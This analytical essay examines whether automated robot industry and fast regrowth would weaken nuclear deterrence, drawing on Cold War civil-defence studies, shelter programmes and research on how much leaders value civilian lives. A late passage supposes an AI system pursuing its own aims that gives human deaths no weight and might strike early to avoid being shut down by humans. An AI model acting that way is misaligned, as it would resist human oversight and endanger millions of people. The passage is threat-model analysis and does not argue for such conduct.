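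During the Cold War, the concern of economists who studied recovery gradually shifted from materials such as steel to organisation. Their models assumed that money, contracts, property rights and incentives to work would still function. Greene, Stokley and Christian, whom Hill quotes, concluded in 1979 that the major unanswered questions were about "management", not physical resources. In 1980, Peterson and colleagues added psychological reactions to a simulation and found that, beyond a certain level of damage, these reactions alone would prevent recovery.

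An automated industry is probably less fragile in this respect. Its machines don't have morale to lose or need to be paid in a trusted currency, and its AI managers could store a complete plan for rebuilding. It would still need rules for whose orders to follow if the government was destroyed or divided, and for who was entitled to the surviving steel. The leader could settle both questions before a war, along with where to store its backups.

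These delays overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. For example, if 10% of the industry survived and its doubling time was 1.2 years, which already allows for construction, regrowth would take four years. Adding two years for the wrong mix and six months for clearing and reorganising would bring the total to six and a half. The six months is a guess, and a leader that had prepared well might avoid most of the two years. Each further strike on the rebuilt plants would set recovery back.

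### Who would be ahead

Premise 4 depends on what everyone else could do in the same six and a half years. The Cold War studies offer little help with this. Hill found that they had neglected the international economy more than any other important topic, although many countries would probably escape direct damage in a nuclear war.

Imagine a third country that has its own automated industry and stays out of the war. Before the war the leader's industry is R times as large (R now stands for this ratio, not for Winter's fixed claims). Afterwards it is sR times as large, so the leader is still ahead only if

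sR > 1.

To still be ahead after retaliation, the leader must have been more than twice as large as the third country if half its industry survives, or more than ten times as large if a tenth survives.

If the leader had four times as much industry as the third country before the war and keeps a tenth of it (R = 4, s = 0.1), it is left with 0.4 times as much as the third country. If both then double their industry every year, the ratio stays at 0.4. After ten years, the leader's industry is about 100 times its prewar size, but the third country's is still 2.5 times as large as the leader's.

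If both countries' industries doubled every six months, the leader would return to its old size in 20 months instead of 40, but it would still be behind by the same ratio. If Premise 1 holds, the leader can rebuild what it lost more easily, but it can regain its rank only if its industry replicates faster than its rivals' industries.

A country with four times its rival's industry is two doublings ahead. Losing 90% of that industry would set it back 3.3 doublings, leaving it 1.3 doublings behind, or about 16 months if industry doubles once a year.

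Delays would put the leader further behind. If its industry didn't grow at all for the first two and a half years, while it cleared rubble and corrected its mix of capital, the third country would grow almost sixfold and the ratio would fall from 0.4 to 0.07. A pause of that length sets an ordinary economy back only a little, though Kahn wrote in 1960 that two or three years' normal growth in Soviet or American GNP mattered more than quite sizeable gains or losses of territory. Three years of growth at 4% a year add about an eighth to an economy, while three years of doubling annually multiply it by eight.

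The leader can catch up if it grows faster. With doubling times T₁ for the leader and T₂ for the third country, it draws level after

log₂(1/(sR)) ÷ (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

years. The table gives the results for R = 4 and s = 0.1 if the leader doubles every year.

| Third country doubles every | Leader draws level after | Leader is four times as large again after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | never | never |
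| 1.2 years | 8 years | 20 years |
| 2 years | 2.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 4 years | 1.8 years | 4.4 years |

An advantage in growth must therefore be large to make much difference in the time that matters. The leader might well have a large one, because its better AI and its factory designs would survive in backups, and a third country that had not yet automated would first have to go through the slow changeover that Binder describes. A third country that had already automated could grow faster than the leader, since it would have no survivors to rescue, a working grid and every supplier still in business. It could also hire or copy what it lacked, and the leader might have to share its technology with that country in exchange for parts the leader could no longer make.

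Equal growth would not go on forever. By Trammell and Korinek's figures, energy use could double about twelve times before humanity was using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Once one country ran out of room to grow, the other could catch up. But the third country would reach that point first, and by then it might have taken over any unclaimed land, sea or orbit.

Even if the leader fell behind, it might have nuclear weapons left after the war, and these would protect it from conquest by a larger neighbour, just as the retaliator's weapons were meant to protect the retaliator. If the leader only wanted to survive, it might not much mind being second. But it took the risk to gain something, perhaps a decisive strategic advantage, and it can't dominate all its rivals with two-fifths of the industry of one of them.

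If the third country was also struck and a fraction s₃ of its industry survives, the ratio becomes sR/s₃. With the same numbers, the leader stays ahead if the third country keeps less than 40% of its industry, and if both keep a tenth, the leader is again four times as large. The retaliator may well be in this position, because the leader would have attacked it. A country that took no part in the war would be in this position only if somebody attacked it.

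That gives a leader expecting heavy losses a motive to strike countries with which it has no quarrel. In a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces, Kahn warned that the United States must not look too dangerous to neutrals, and should not threaten them with near annihilation because of its quarrel with the Russians. Neutrals with nuclear weapons could work out the leader's motive too, and would have reason to side with the retaliator before the war began.

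## Why a population cannot be replaced, and how far it could be protected

Premise 5 holds that the leader can regrow most of what it would mind losing. Robots can rebuild its factories but can't replace the people whom retaliation kills, so the premise depends first on how much of the damage is human and on whether robots could also keep people alive.

### Regaining a number and replacing a person

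If a share q of a population dies and the population then grows at a rate r a year, it is back at its old size after

ln(1/(1 − q)) ÷ ln(1 + r)

years. A country that loses a quarter of its people and grows by 0.5% a year, roughly the recent American rate, needs about 58 years.

| Share lost | People, growing 0.5% a year | People, growing 1% a year | Industry, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
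| 10% | 21 years | 11 years | 8 weeks |
| 25% | 58 years | 29 years | 5 months |
| 50% | 139 years | 70 years | 1 year |

China's population has been shrinking since 2022, so on its present trend China would never regain the number at all.

A baby boom or immigration would shorten these times. A country could even return to its prewar population within ten years by admitting enough foreigners, but that would not bring back the people killed in the war.

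Factories, unlike people, can be replaced, because nobody cares which of two identical factories they have. If a strike destroys a steelworks and robots build an identical one two years later, the owner has lost two years of steel production. An AI restored from a backup loses only what it learned after its last backup.

The damage d in the formula for deterrence therefore has two parts, and regrowth reduces only the part that comes from lost industry.

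### Japanese cities after 1945

Cities can recover quickly from bombing, but this does not necessarily mean that populations do. The best-known evidence of cities recovering is *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002), which followed 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. American bombers targeted 66 Japanese cities, where they destroyed almost half of all buildings and two-thirds of productive capacity and killed 300,000 people. About 80% of the cities in the sample were almost untouched, so they could serve as a comparison.

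Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the national population. Because many things besides bombing changed that share between 1940 and 1947, they used only the part of the change that deaths and destroyed buildings per head could explain. They then estimated how much of it the city had reversed by 1960, on a scale where 0 means no recovery and −1 means complete recovery. The estimate was −1.05. After they allowed for each city's prewar growth rate, it was −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965. The typical bombed city thus took 15 to 20 years to regain its place. Government reconstruction money explained little of this recovery. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960, and the money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth in each city.

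Japan did not recover the lives it lost, but most of the people missing from its bombed cities in 1947 were refugees who had lost their homes and could go back. In the 144 cities that had any casualties, the average share killed was 1%.

The measure also cannot support any conclusion about lives, because it uses each city's share of the population. If an attack killed a quarter of the people in every city and village, those shares would stay the same and the method would show no damage.

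Returning refugees couldn't have made up the losses in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Davis and Weinstein put the immediate deaths at 20.8% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, figures they think are too low. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima did so a little more slowly than most cities. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a later study of Hiroshima alone, finds that activity within the city had returned to its prewar pattern within five years, even though the bomb had destroyed the whole centre. But the outskirts had survived, and newcomers could arrive from the rest of Japan. An attack on several hundred cities at once would leave far fewer people to repopulate them.

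Bombed cities in Japan did remain attractive locations. In a follow-up covering 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a bombed city typically regained even its specific industries. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research by Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004) in which West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, but East German cities did not.

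### Why people are more exposed than machines

A country can put a robot factory in a desert, but most of its people live in towns. In the early 1980s the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) mapped about 400 areas at high risk from the direct effects of nuclear weapons. About 145 million people, two-thirds of the US population, lived in them.

A nuclear attack can kill many people even when they are not the target. In the attack on oil refineries that OTA studied, two of the 80 warheads fell on refineries in Philadelphia. OTA estimated that 135,000 of the 155,000 people living within two miles (3 kilometres) of the explosions would die, as would 410,000 of the 785,000 within five miles (8 kilometres).

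Fallout would kill unprotected people over a much larger area than blast would wreck factories. A warhead that explodes on the ground throws up radioactive dust, which the wind can carry for hundreds of kilometres. *Strategic Considerations in Planning a Counterevacuation* (Chester, Cristy and Haaland, 1975), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, considers a Soviet attack in which 5,000 megatons arrived and half of it exploded on the ground. Unprotected people would receive a lethal dose across about a quarter of the contiguous United States. If the attack consisted of 5,000 one-megaton warheads, each wrecking factories over 50 square kilometres, the blast would wreck factories across only about 3% of the same land. A factory in the 22% with lethal fallout but no blast damage would probably still run, since most machines tolerate far more radiation than people do.

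Injured people also need treatment much sooner than damaged machines need repair. A lathe with a bent shaft can lie in the rubble for a year until a robot fixes it, but someone with severe burns needs a hospital within hours, and the hospitals are in the cities too. Soot from burning cities might also cool the climate and ruin harvests far from any target, and spreading out factories would not prevent that.

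### How many people would die

The number of deaths depends heavily on the size of the attack and on what people do beforehand. OTA estimates that the refinery attack would kill five million Americans if every warhead exploded in the air, and 3.2 million if the warheads exploded on the ground, because the blast would cover a smaller area. Both estimates assume that a tenth of the people in large cities have already left and that many of the rest shelter in basements and subways.

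OTA compared three government studies from the late 1970s of an all-out Soviet attack with thousands of warheads, most of them with yields of a megaton or more. The table shows deaths in millions, out of a population of about 220 million.

| Study | No civil defence | Existing shelters near home | Cities evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, all ground bursts | 155–165 | 110–145 | 40–55 |
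| Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, half ground bursts | 122 | 100 | 20 |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, about 60% air bursts | 105–131 | 76–85 | not given |

These figures cover deaths in the first 30 days after an attack on military and economic targets. They leave out injured people who die later and anyone who starves because the economy has collapsed. OTA thought that an attacker trying to kill as many people as possible would cause perhaps 10 to 20 million more immediate deaths. The increase is small because most factories stood near people's homes.

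Today's arsenals are smaller than the one in the table, and most of their warheads are less powerful, so the table's totals are probably too high for a present-day war. The refinery attack, which killed about 63,000 people per warhead, is a rough guide to a smaller attack. If China landed all 620 of its warheads on the United States with the same effect, about 39 million people would die, or 11% of the population. The toll would be lower because China couldn't deliver them all and the later warheads would fall on smaller towns. But even a third of 39 million is about 13 million people, more than thirty times the number of Americans who died in the Second World War.

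### What robots could do for people

A leader with robot industry could do far more to protect its people than any Cold War government could. In Switzerland, owners of new houses who don't build a required shelter pay a fee of 1,400 francs, about $1,700, for each missing place. At that price, shelter places for 340 million Americans would cost about $580 billion. An industry that starts with Binder's $34 trillion of capital and doubles every year makes new capital worth about $64 billion a day, so the shelters would take nine days of its production. The fee probably understates the cost of a separate shelter, and people who had to live there for months would need much more room and equipment. If each place cost ten times as much, the shelters would take three months of production. That would delay the industry's growth, but a government that took the threat seriously might well accept that.

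Storing enough food is also manageable. A person needs roughly 0.7 kilograms of dry food a day, so a year's supply for everyone in the United States is about 87 million tonnes, around a fifth of the country's annual grain harvest. Robots could build silos and spread them out.

They could also build homes away from the cities. If Americans were spread evenly across the contiguous United States, about 44 would live on each square kilometre. By OTA's figures, the blast from a one-megaton warhead could destroy refineries up to about 6.9 kilometres away, within a circle of 150 square kilometres. If it killed everyone in that circle, 6,700 people would die, about a tenth as many as each warhead killed in the refinery attack. At that rate, 1,500 warheads would kill 10 million people, or 3% of the population, if they all landed. Fallout would still reach the survivors, so these homes would also need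 shelters.

People might not leave cities even if machines did the work. They would no longer have to live near a job, but family and friends could still keep them there, as they drew many Japanese refugees back to burned cities. Japanese regions that were densely settled in the year 725 still tended to be densely settled in 1998.

The remaining option is to evacuate the cities only when war seems close. Chester and colleagues thought that Americans had enough cars to empty most cities in a day, compared with three days for the Soviet Union, and that evacuees could dig good fallout shelters within 48 hours. They worried more about how long the country could stay evacuated. After a few days without its workers, the economy would be under great pressure, and the President would have to bargain in a hurry. To deal with this, Soviet plans had essential workers commute back to the cities, where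 they would be exposed. Robot factories remove the problem because they keep running while everybody is away, so a leader could keep its people out of the cities for months and leave almost nobody behind on shift.

### The Swiss shelters

Switzerland has come closest to sheltering a whole population. A 1963 law required a shelter in every new dwelling. According to the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*, the country now has around 370,000 shelters, with places in principle for all its inhabitants. The shelters have reinforced concrete shells, blast doors and filtered air. The LessWrong commenter who cited Switzerland was therefore right that a country can build shelters for its population, and Switzerland did so without robots.

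But it took decades, and coverage is uneven. Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* reports that the canton of Bern has places for 107% of its inhabitants and Geneva for 76%. Much of the equipment is wearing out, and many owners have turned their shelters into wine cellars or party rooms. Robots could do the maintenance.

The more serious limits come from what the shelters are for. NPR's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers* explains that Swiss officials in the Cold War expected fallout from a war between other countries and thought a direct hit on Switzerland unlikely. The leader, by contrast, would be the retaliator's main target. Switzerland also generally designed its shelters for stays of at most 14 days, with as little as one square metre per person, and current plans assume repeated stays of a few hours to a few days.

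Large shelters have drawbacks. The Sonnenberg bunker in Lucerne had room for 20,000 people, a third of the city's population at the time. The government cut its capacity to 2,000 in 2002, partly because of doubts about managing so many people underground. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection still prefers larger shelters, which it considers cheaper and easier to organise. But in a country that expected a direct attack, a shelter for 20,000 would be an attractive target.

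### American plans to empty the cities

From the mid-1970s the United States planned to rely on evacuation, which officials called crisis relocation. FEMA wanted to move the 145 million people in high-risk areas into the surrounding countryside during the three to seven days of warning it expected. It believed up to 80% of the population could then survive the initial attack, compared with about 40% under existing arrangements.

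Congress's auditors found that the US civil defence programme still consisted mostly of plans, many of them unfinished. GAO's *The Federal Emergency Management Agency's Plan For Revitalizing U.S. Civil Defense* (1984) reports that by the end of the 1983 financial year, officials had finished 1,489 of the 3,135 basic plans they needed and none of the plans for keeping evacuees alive once they arrived. FEMA had put the areas around missile and bomber bases first and done less for the big cities, where evacuation could save the most people. Stocking the shelters would have cost almost $1.2 billion over seven years, but Congress provided no money for it in 1983. Of 3,063 emergency command centres, 2,713 fell short of FEMA's standards. Most local governments cooperated, at least by providing information, but 39 refused to take any part.

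In the mid-1980s the White House budget office proposed cutting civil defence spending from $181 million to $119 million. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* said the cut appeared to end crisis relocation. After the Cold War, civil defence bodies merged into general emergency management agencies, according to CNA's *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (2026).

Cheap robot labour would have fixed much of this by building and stocking the shelters and equipping the command centres. But money was only part of the problem. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, objected in 1982 that relocation would take at least a week, and would work only if the attack came neither too early nor too late and the enemy didn't target the places where the evacuees had gone. Robots might shorten the week, but they couldn't control when the enemy attacked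 or where it aimed.

### Warning and waiting

Owners of Swiss shelters have five days to get them ready, and the law allows people half an hour to walk to them, or an hour in the mountains. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader surprised by an attack would save only people whose shelters were ready and close by.

The leader would choose when to act, so it could move its people to safety first, an advantage Cold War planners could not count on. But nobody can hide the movement of a hundred million people. American planners counted on being able to see a Soviet evacuation. FEMA thought a surprise attack highly unlikely because the Soviets would need at least a week to empty their cities, and the United States could use that week to do the same.

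A retaliator that saw the leader's cities emptying could send its submarines to sea, disperse its mobile launchers and put its bombers on alert. In the formula for deterrence, the evacuation lowers d but raises n. In 1978 ACDA, the arms control agency, estimated that Soviet blast shelters might reduce deaths by 20%, and that extra American weapons alerted during the crisis could cancel the benefit. A leader that hopes to destroy the retaliator's weapons in a surprise attack therefore has to leave its own people exposed until the attack begins. The retaliator might also decide to fire before the evacuation was complete.

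Most evacuations would probably end without a war, as Chester and colleagues also thought. They regarded evacuation as a diplomatic tool in a confrontation. They expected Americans to ignore the next order to leave after one or two false alarms, so they proposed evacuating only once and then building permanent shelters. OTA cites preliminary government findings that the economic effects of a false alarm could last one to three years. Robot industry would reduce the economic cost, but it wouldn't make people more willing to leave home again after false alarms.

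If war came, fallout would keep most people sheltered for only a few weeks. Its radiation drops to about a tenth each time its age increases sevenfold, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth as strong as it was after one hour. People would have to stay sheltered for months if the fallout were unusually heavy or the war weren't over. A retaliator with submarines left could hold back some missiles and wait for people to come out, and a country that had planned for two weeks underground couldn't outlast it. A leader with well-built shelters and a year's food could wait much longer, though millions of families would have to endure the months underground.

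Estimates of how many Soviet citizens would die after an evacuation vary widely, partly because they rest on different assumptions about the attacker. OTA cites a Boeing study in which only 2% of the Soviet population, about five million people, died if everyone evacuated as planned and built hasty shelters. Without protection from fallout, the figure was 8%. ACDA replied that if the United States wanted to kill people, it could explode its reserve weapons on the ground where the evacuees were and kill 70 to 85 million. Chester and colleagues thought an attack on evacuees unlikely because it would leave the enemy's industry almost untouched. But an attacker would have little reason to target industry instead if that industry would regrow anyway.

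### How much of the threat is left

Let h be the share of the original damage, as the leader values it, that comes from deaths. If protection reduces the human loss to a fraction u of what it was, and dispersal and regrowth reduce the industrial loss to a fraction v, the damage that remains is

h × u + (1 − h) × v

of the original. The table gives the result for three values of h. (How leaders really weigh deaths is a separate question.) Where industry is only partly safe, v is a fifth, a guess at the cost of rebuilding and of going without the output meanwhile. For people, the second row uses ACDA's estimate for blast shelters, and the third uses FEMA's hope that evacuation would cut deaths from 60% of the population to 20%.

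| Protection | h = 50% | h = 80% | h = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry completely safe, people exposed | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Industry partly safe, people in blast shelters | 50% | 68% | 77% |
| Industry partly safe, cities successfully evacuated | 27% | 31% | 33% |

If deaths make up most of what the leader fears, making industry perfectly safe weakens the threat only slightly. Assuming damage is proportional to warheads, with h at 80%, the retaliator could restore the threat by landing a quarter more warheads. After a successful evacuation, it would have to land more than three times the original number. Robots might therefore weaken deterrence more by digging shelters than by copying themselves.

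With the evacuation in the last row, a fifth of the population would still die, and the country would need about 45 years to regain its numbers, growing 0.5% a year. A fifth was also the low end of McNamara's range for the share of the Soviet population that the United States had to be able to kill. To get well below a fifth, the leader would need to limit deaths to something like Boeing's 2%, which for the United States today would be almost seven million people. Boeing's figure also depends on nobody aiming at the evacuees.

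## Whose losses restrain a leader

Two leaders could expect to lose the same factories and the same number of people, and yet the threat might stop only one of them, because they care about those people to different degrees. To put this into numbers, measure every loss in years of the country's prewar production. The expected cost of retaliation is then

p × (L + w × D).

Here p is the probability that the retaliation lands, L is the production lost while industry regrows, and D is the percentage of the population that dies. The weight w is the number of years of production the leader would give up to save 1% of the population, leaving aside the work those people do.

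Fast regrowth reduces only L. If a fraction s of industry survives and then doubles every T years, the production lost before it returns to its old size is

L = T × (ln(1/s) − 1 + s) ÷ ln 2,

so an industry that doubles ten times as fast loses a tenth as much.

McNamara thought the Soviet Union would be deterred by the loss of half of its industry and, at the low end of his range, a fifth of its people. For those losses, L is 2.8 years if industry doubles every ten years, roughly the Soviet pace after the Second World War, and 0.3 years if it doubles every year.

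When American regulators assess safety rules, they typically value each death prevented at about $13 million. At that value, the deaths of 1% of Americans, or 3.4 million people, count for $44 trillion, about a year and a half of American output. This gives a high weight, with w at 1.5, and the death of a fifth of the population then counts for as much as 30 years of production. A ruler who would give up only 18 days of production to save 1% of the population has a low weight, with w at 0.05. For that ruler, the death of a fifth of the population counts for as much as one year of production.

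The table shows the cost in years of production if retaliation is certain.

| | Industry doubles every 10 years | Industry doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| High weight | 2.8 + 30 = 32.8 | 0.3 + 30 = 30.3 |
| Low weight | 2.8 + 1 = 3.8 | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 |

Fast regrowth lowers the loss by 8% for the leader who gives deaths the high weight and by two-thirds for the other. Even the high weight may be too low. The regulators' figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, and a leader might think no amount of production could make up for the death of a fifth of the nation.

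Nobody knows what weight real leaders use. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, asked whether a threat to kill, say, 10 million Russians would be enough to deter Moscow. Those deaths, about 5% of the Soviet population, would count as much as losing seven years of production at the high weight and three months at the low one.

### How large a lead each leader needs

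In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author answered the comment about the surviving 1% with the idea of the "size" of a decisive strategic advantage. Actors need a much smaller lead before they will risk a strike if they care mainly about future outcomes, can easily be rebuilt or tolerate risk well. States that value what they already have, such as their civilians, need a lead large enough to make victory certain, with almost no losses. The author thought a democratic United States would not try to overpower China unless it was basically certain of avoiding a catastrophic response.

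A lead in AI lowers p, for instance by making submarines easier to find or missiles easier to intercept. Suppose the prize is worth three years of production and the leader keeps it even after retaliation, which is a generous assumption because a neutral country might emerge from the war strongest. With fast regrowth, the high-weight leader goes ahead only if the chance of retaliation is below about 10%. The low-weight leader goes ahead even if retaliation is certain, whereas with slow regrowth the chance had to be below 79%.

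A 10% risk is still much higher than "basically certain" would allow. To lower the limit to 1%, the weight would have to be ten times higher or the prize ten times smaller.

Concern for the future makes the prize look bigger. If winning raises production by 10% permanently, a leader who discounts the future by 5% a year values that gain at two years of production, and one who discounts it by 1% values it at ten. For a prize worth ten years of production, even the high-weight leader would accept a one-in-three chance of retaliation. The author contrasts actors who care about the future with states that care about their civilians, but a government could care about both, and would then be easier to tempt than the contrast suggests.

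### A ruler who no longer needs workers

The reply also makes a claim about w itself. Once a country has automated its industry and defence, its rulers no longer need civilians for practical purposes, and the author sees this as a "perverse strategic incentive" to stop caring about them. The claim applies only if the main decision-makers are themselves safe from the consequences.

The practical need for workers can be estimated from labour's share of output, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts at around 60% in the United States. Losing a fifth of all workers would therefore cut output by about 12% at first, and by less as the population recovered over the next 45 years. The total loss would be about 2.8 years of production, which happens to match the loss from the factories when regrowth is slow.

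With this included, automation and fast regrowth together reduce the high-weight leader's loss from retaliation by 15%, from 35.6 to 30.3 years, and the low-weight leader's by 80%, from 6.6 to 1.3 years. A leader who had valued people only for their work would no longer have a reason to protect them, and might even resent the cost of feeding them.

The author worries less about leaders who set out to win a nuclear war than about leaders who take more risks short of one, by seizing resources or making demands that could end in war. Before automation, the low-weight leader would make a demand carrying a 2% chance of retaliation only for a prize worth at least 48 days of production. After automation, nine days' worth is enough. For the high-weight leader, the minimum falls only from eight and a half months of production to a little over seven.

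All this assumes that w stays fixed. Whether rulers would also come to care less about their people for the people's own sake depends on why they care now.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. If AI systems did the work and produced the tax revenue, states would have less reason to serve their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice and for drafting laws that voters could hardly understand. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment, and the essay describes the incentive to discount civilians as its military version.

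Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending harm, and people could stay comfortable while they lost their influence. But in the military version, somebody has to decide that the gains are worth risking other people's lives. Gradual disempowerment could make that decision easier, because few people would still be in a position to object.

The usual evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or other resources and need little tax from their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most citizens of such states live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the government has used oil money to give citizens jobs and subsidies. Kulveit and colleagues argue more carefully that such states can buy the loyalty of important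 groups and listen less to everyone else. Rentier states are therefore decent evidence that citizens lose political influence when rulers don't need their taxes, but much weaker evidence that rulers become willing to let citizens die.

The war in Ukraine offers a more direct comparison. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes an assault near the town of Lyptsi in December 2024 in which drones and unmanned ground vehicles took Russian positions with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. Ukraine is short of people, so even inferior robots are worth buying if they save soldiers. Russia has more than three times the population and is more willing to lose soldiers. This fits the idea that states protect people when people are scarce. But scarcity may not be the whole explanation, because Russia is also a dictatorship and short of advanced electronics.

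Automation could make foreigners seem more expendable too. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes states that use robots to mine, farm and manufacture, and so rely less on trade and value their relations with other countries less. A leader in that position would lose less by wrecking a rival's economy.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people who depend on AI are permanently disempowered only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. Citizens who can still remove a government can punish it for gambling with their lives, but they would have to act before robots had replaced the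 police and the army.

### Officers, rulers and conscience

Many officers have families in cities that retaliation would hit. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies its security forces, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Individual officers can also refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with helping to avert nuclear war in the past, and asks whether military AI could leave room for that kind of disobedience. It suggests that countries might benefit from insisting that their adversaries keep humans in charge.

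Robots weaken this check because they may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, as the LessWrong post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues. One commenter replied that no number of robots could secure a country's mines against a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or drive out everyone living there. That objection is strongest where people live close to industry. A leader who had spread factories across empty land would have less to fear from sabotage.

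Engineers would keep their influence over a leader. Severini expects power to pass from citizens to the firms that build and maintain the machines, and cites Google, which left the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. Like soldiers, these engineers have families they could lose in a nuclear strike, but there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers today, and a ruler could give them all good shelters.

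Rulers also have their own survival to consider. In 1980 President Carter's Directive 59 called for plans to strike Soviet "military and control targets", which according to the National Security Archive included command and control as well as forces. A dictator who cares nothing for the public may care deeply about the bunkers, officials and communications that keep him in power. The author's condition that decision-makers be safe is therefore hard to meet, though robots that dig shelters for the public could dig deeper ones for the government.

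Economic need has never fully explained why governments protect people. OTA thought that a few million survivors could keep a reasonably modern economy going under favourable conditions, yet no American president has treated the rest of the population as expendable. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who will never work again. A defender of the disempowerment argument can answer that pensioners vote and that their children pay taxes.

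Enemy civilians make a better test, because they neither vote nor work for the leader. Kahn suspected that most governments would avoid attacking cities even without a military reason to hold back. His reason, in a remark Wohlstetter repeats, was that hardly anyone wants history to remember him as the first to kill 100,000 people. But *Restraint or Propellant?*, a study of wars between states from 1900 to 2003, finds democracies significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. Conscience seems to restrain governments somewhat, but is hard to rely on when they are losing or a war drags on.

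### An elected government, a dictatorship and an AI

No state has ever started a war expecting nuclear weapons to land on its own cities, so the evidence on how many casualties governments will tolerate comes mainly from conventional wars. Losses in those wars were usually far smaller than a nuclear attack on cities would cause, and leaders often underestimated them.

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010), in *Bear Any Burden?*, studied wars between states from 1900 to 2005 and found that highly democratic states suffered significantly fewer military and civilian deaths. They think leaders who answer to voters try harder to limit deaths, mainly by building stronger forces, joining powerful coalitions, choosing tactics that protect soldiers and fighting far from home. None of these methods would stop a missile already on its way. The finding suggests that elected leaders care a lot about limiting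 deaths, but it doesn't show what they would do if they couldn't keep a war away from their own people.

Democracy is also associated with fewer deaths in civil wars. In *Explaining the Severity of Civil Wars*, Lacina found that democracy predicted low combat deaths between 1946 and 2002 better than wealth or military strength did.

Voters may be less careful about war when other people bear the losses. Jonathan Caverley has argued that a democracy can become too aggressive if it fights with expensive equipment, because the average voter supplies few of the soldiers and the rich pay most of the taxes. Robot armies would strengthen this effect by replacing more of the soldiers. But nuclear retaliation would hit the voters themselves, so automation could make an elected government more willing to fight small distant wars without making it much more willing to risk its cities.

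*The political cost of war mobilization in democracies and dictatorships* reports recent research finding that fighting or losing a war harms the careers of elected leaders no more than those of dictators. The paper argues that mobilisation, when military spending rises and social spending often falls, does hurt elected leaders more. If that is right, a robot industry would remove some of the restraint on elected governments, because it could produce weapons without conscription or pension cuts.

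Elections can also push leaders towards war. *Democracies more prone to start wars* (Velasco, 2018) reports research in which public pressure made elected leaders more aggressive than autocrats, with some exceptions. A leader who fears looking weak may accept a 2% risk of retaliation that voters would refuse if they knew the figure.

A contributor to a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum on security studies, argues that an autocrat free of democratic pressure does not bear the burdens of war and can make the poor pay or fight. This is the best reason to give a population's losses a low weight when its leader is a dictator. The Soviet Union lost some 27 million people in the Second World War and fought on, but it was fighting an invader that meant to destroy it, so this is weak evidence of the losses Stalin would have accepted for the sake of a gain. France was a democracy in 1914, and it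 also fought on while losing more than 3% of its population.

Other evidence makes the gap between regimes look smaller or less regular:

- In a model described in Kellogg Insight's *Is Democracy Good for Peace?*, leaders of limited democracies are the most likely to act on foreign threats. They can lose office for looking weak but rarely for an unnecessary war, while a strong dictator can afford to back down.
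- Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders bargain more readily when a bad outcome is unlikely to cost them their job, and losing the job is not too dangerous. A dictator who expects prison or death after a humiliation has reason to gamble.
- Horowitz tested several explanations for how long different regimes fight in ethnic civil wars over territory. Tolerance of the war's costs was the weakest of them.

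In a fast crisis, much also depends on one person in either system. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that the American President and the Chinese General Secretary already hold highly centralised power. The President can order a nuclear launch without asking Congress. Institutions that make an elected government careful over a four-year term may do little to restrain a decision made within hours.

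An AI system pursuing its own aims is the simplest case to calculate, but it has the least evidence behind it. If the AI gives human deaths no weight and already has a complete automated industry, w is zero and the only loss left to count is 0.3 years of production. It would then accept a 2% risk of retaliation for a gain worth two days' output. An AI that still depended on human workers, or on chip plants it could not replace, would have much more to lose, however little weight it gave human deaths.

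Such an AI might still choose not to strike early. An actor that cares mainly about the distant future also loses little by waiting, and could use the time to build more factories, store more chips and improve its defences until retaliation hardly mattered. It would have a reason to hurry if it expected humans to shut it down or a rival to overtake it, so the author's point that such actors need a smaller lead applies mainly in those cases.

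## What a rival could do in reply

The calculations so far hold the retaliator's arsenal and targets fixed while the leader spreads its factories, stores parts and digs shelters. A real rival would have years to watch these preparations and respond.

### Aiming at people instead of factories

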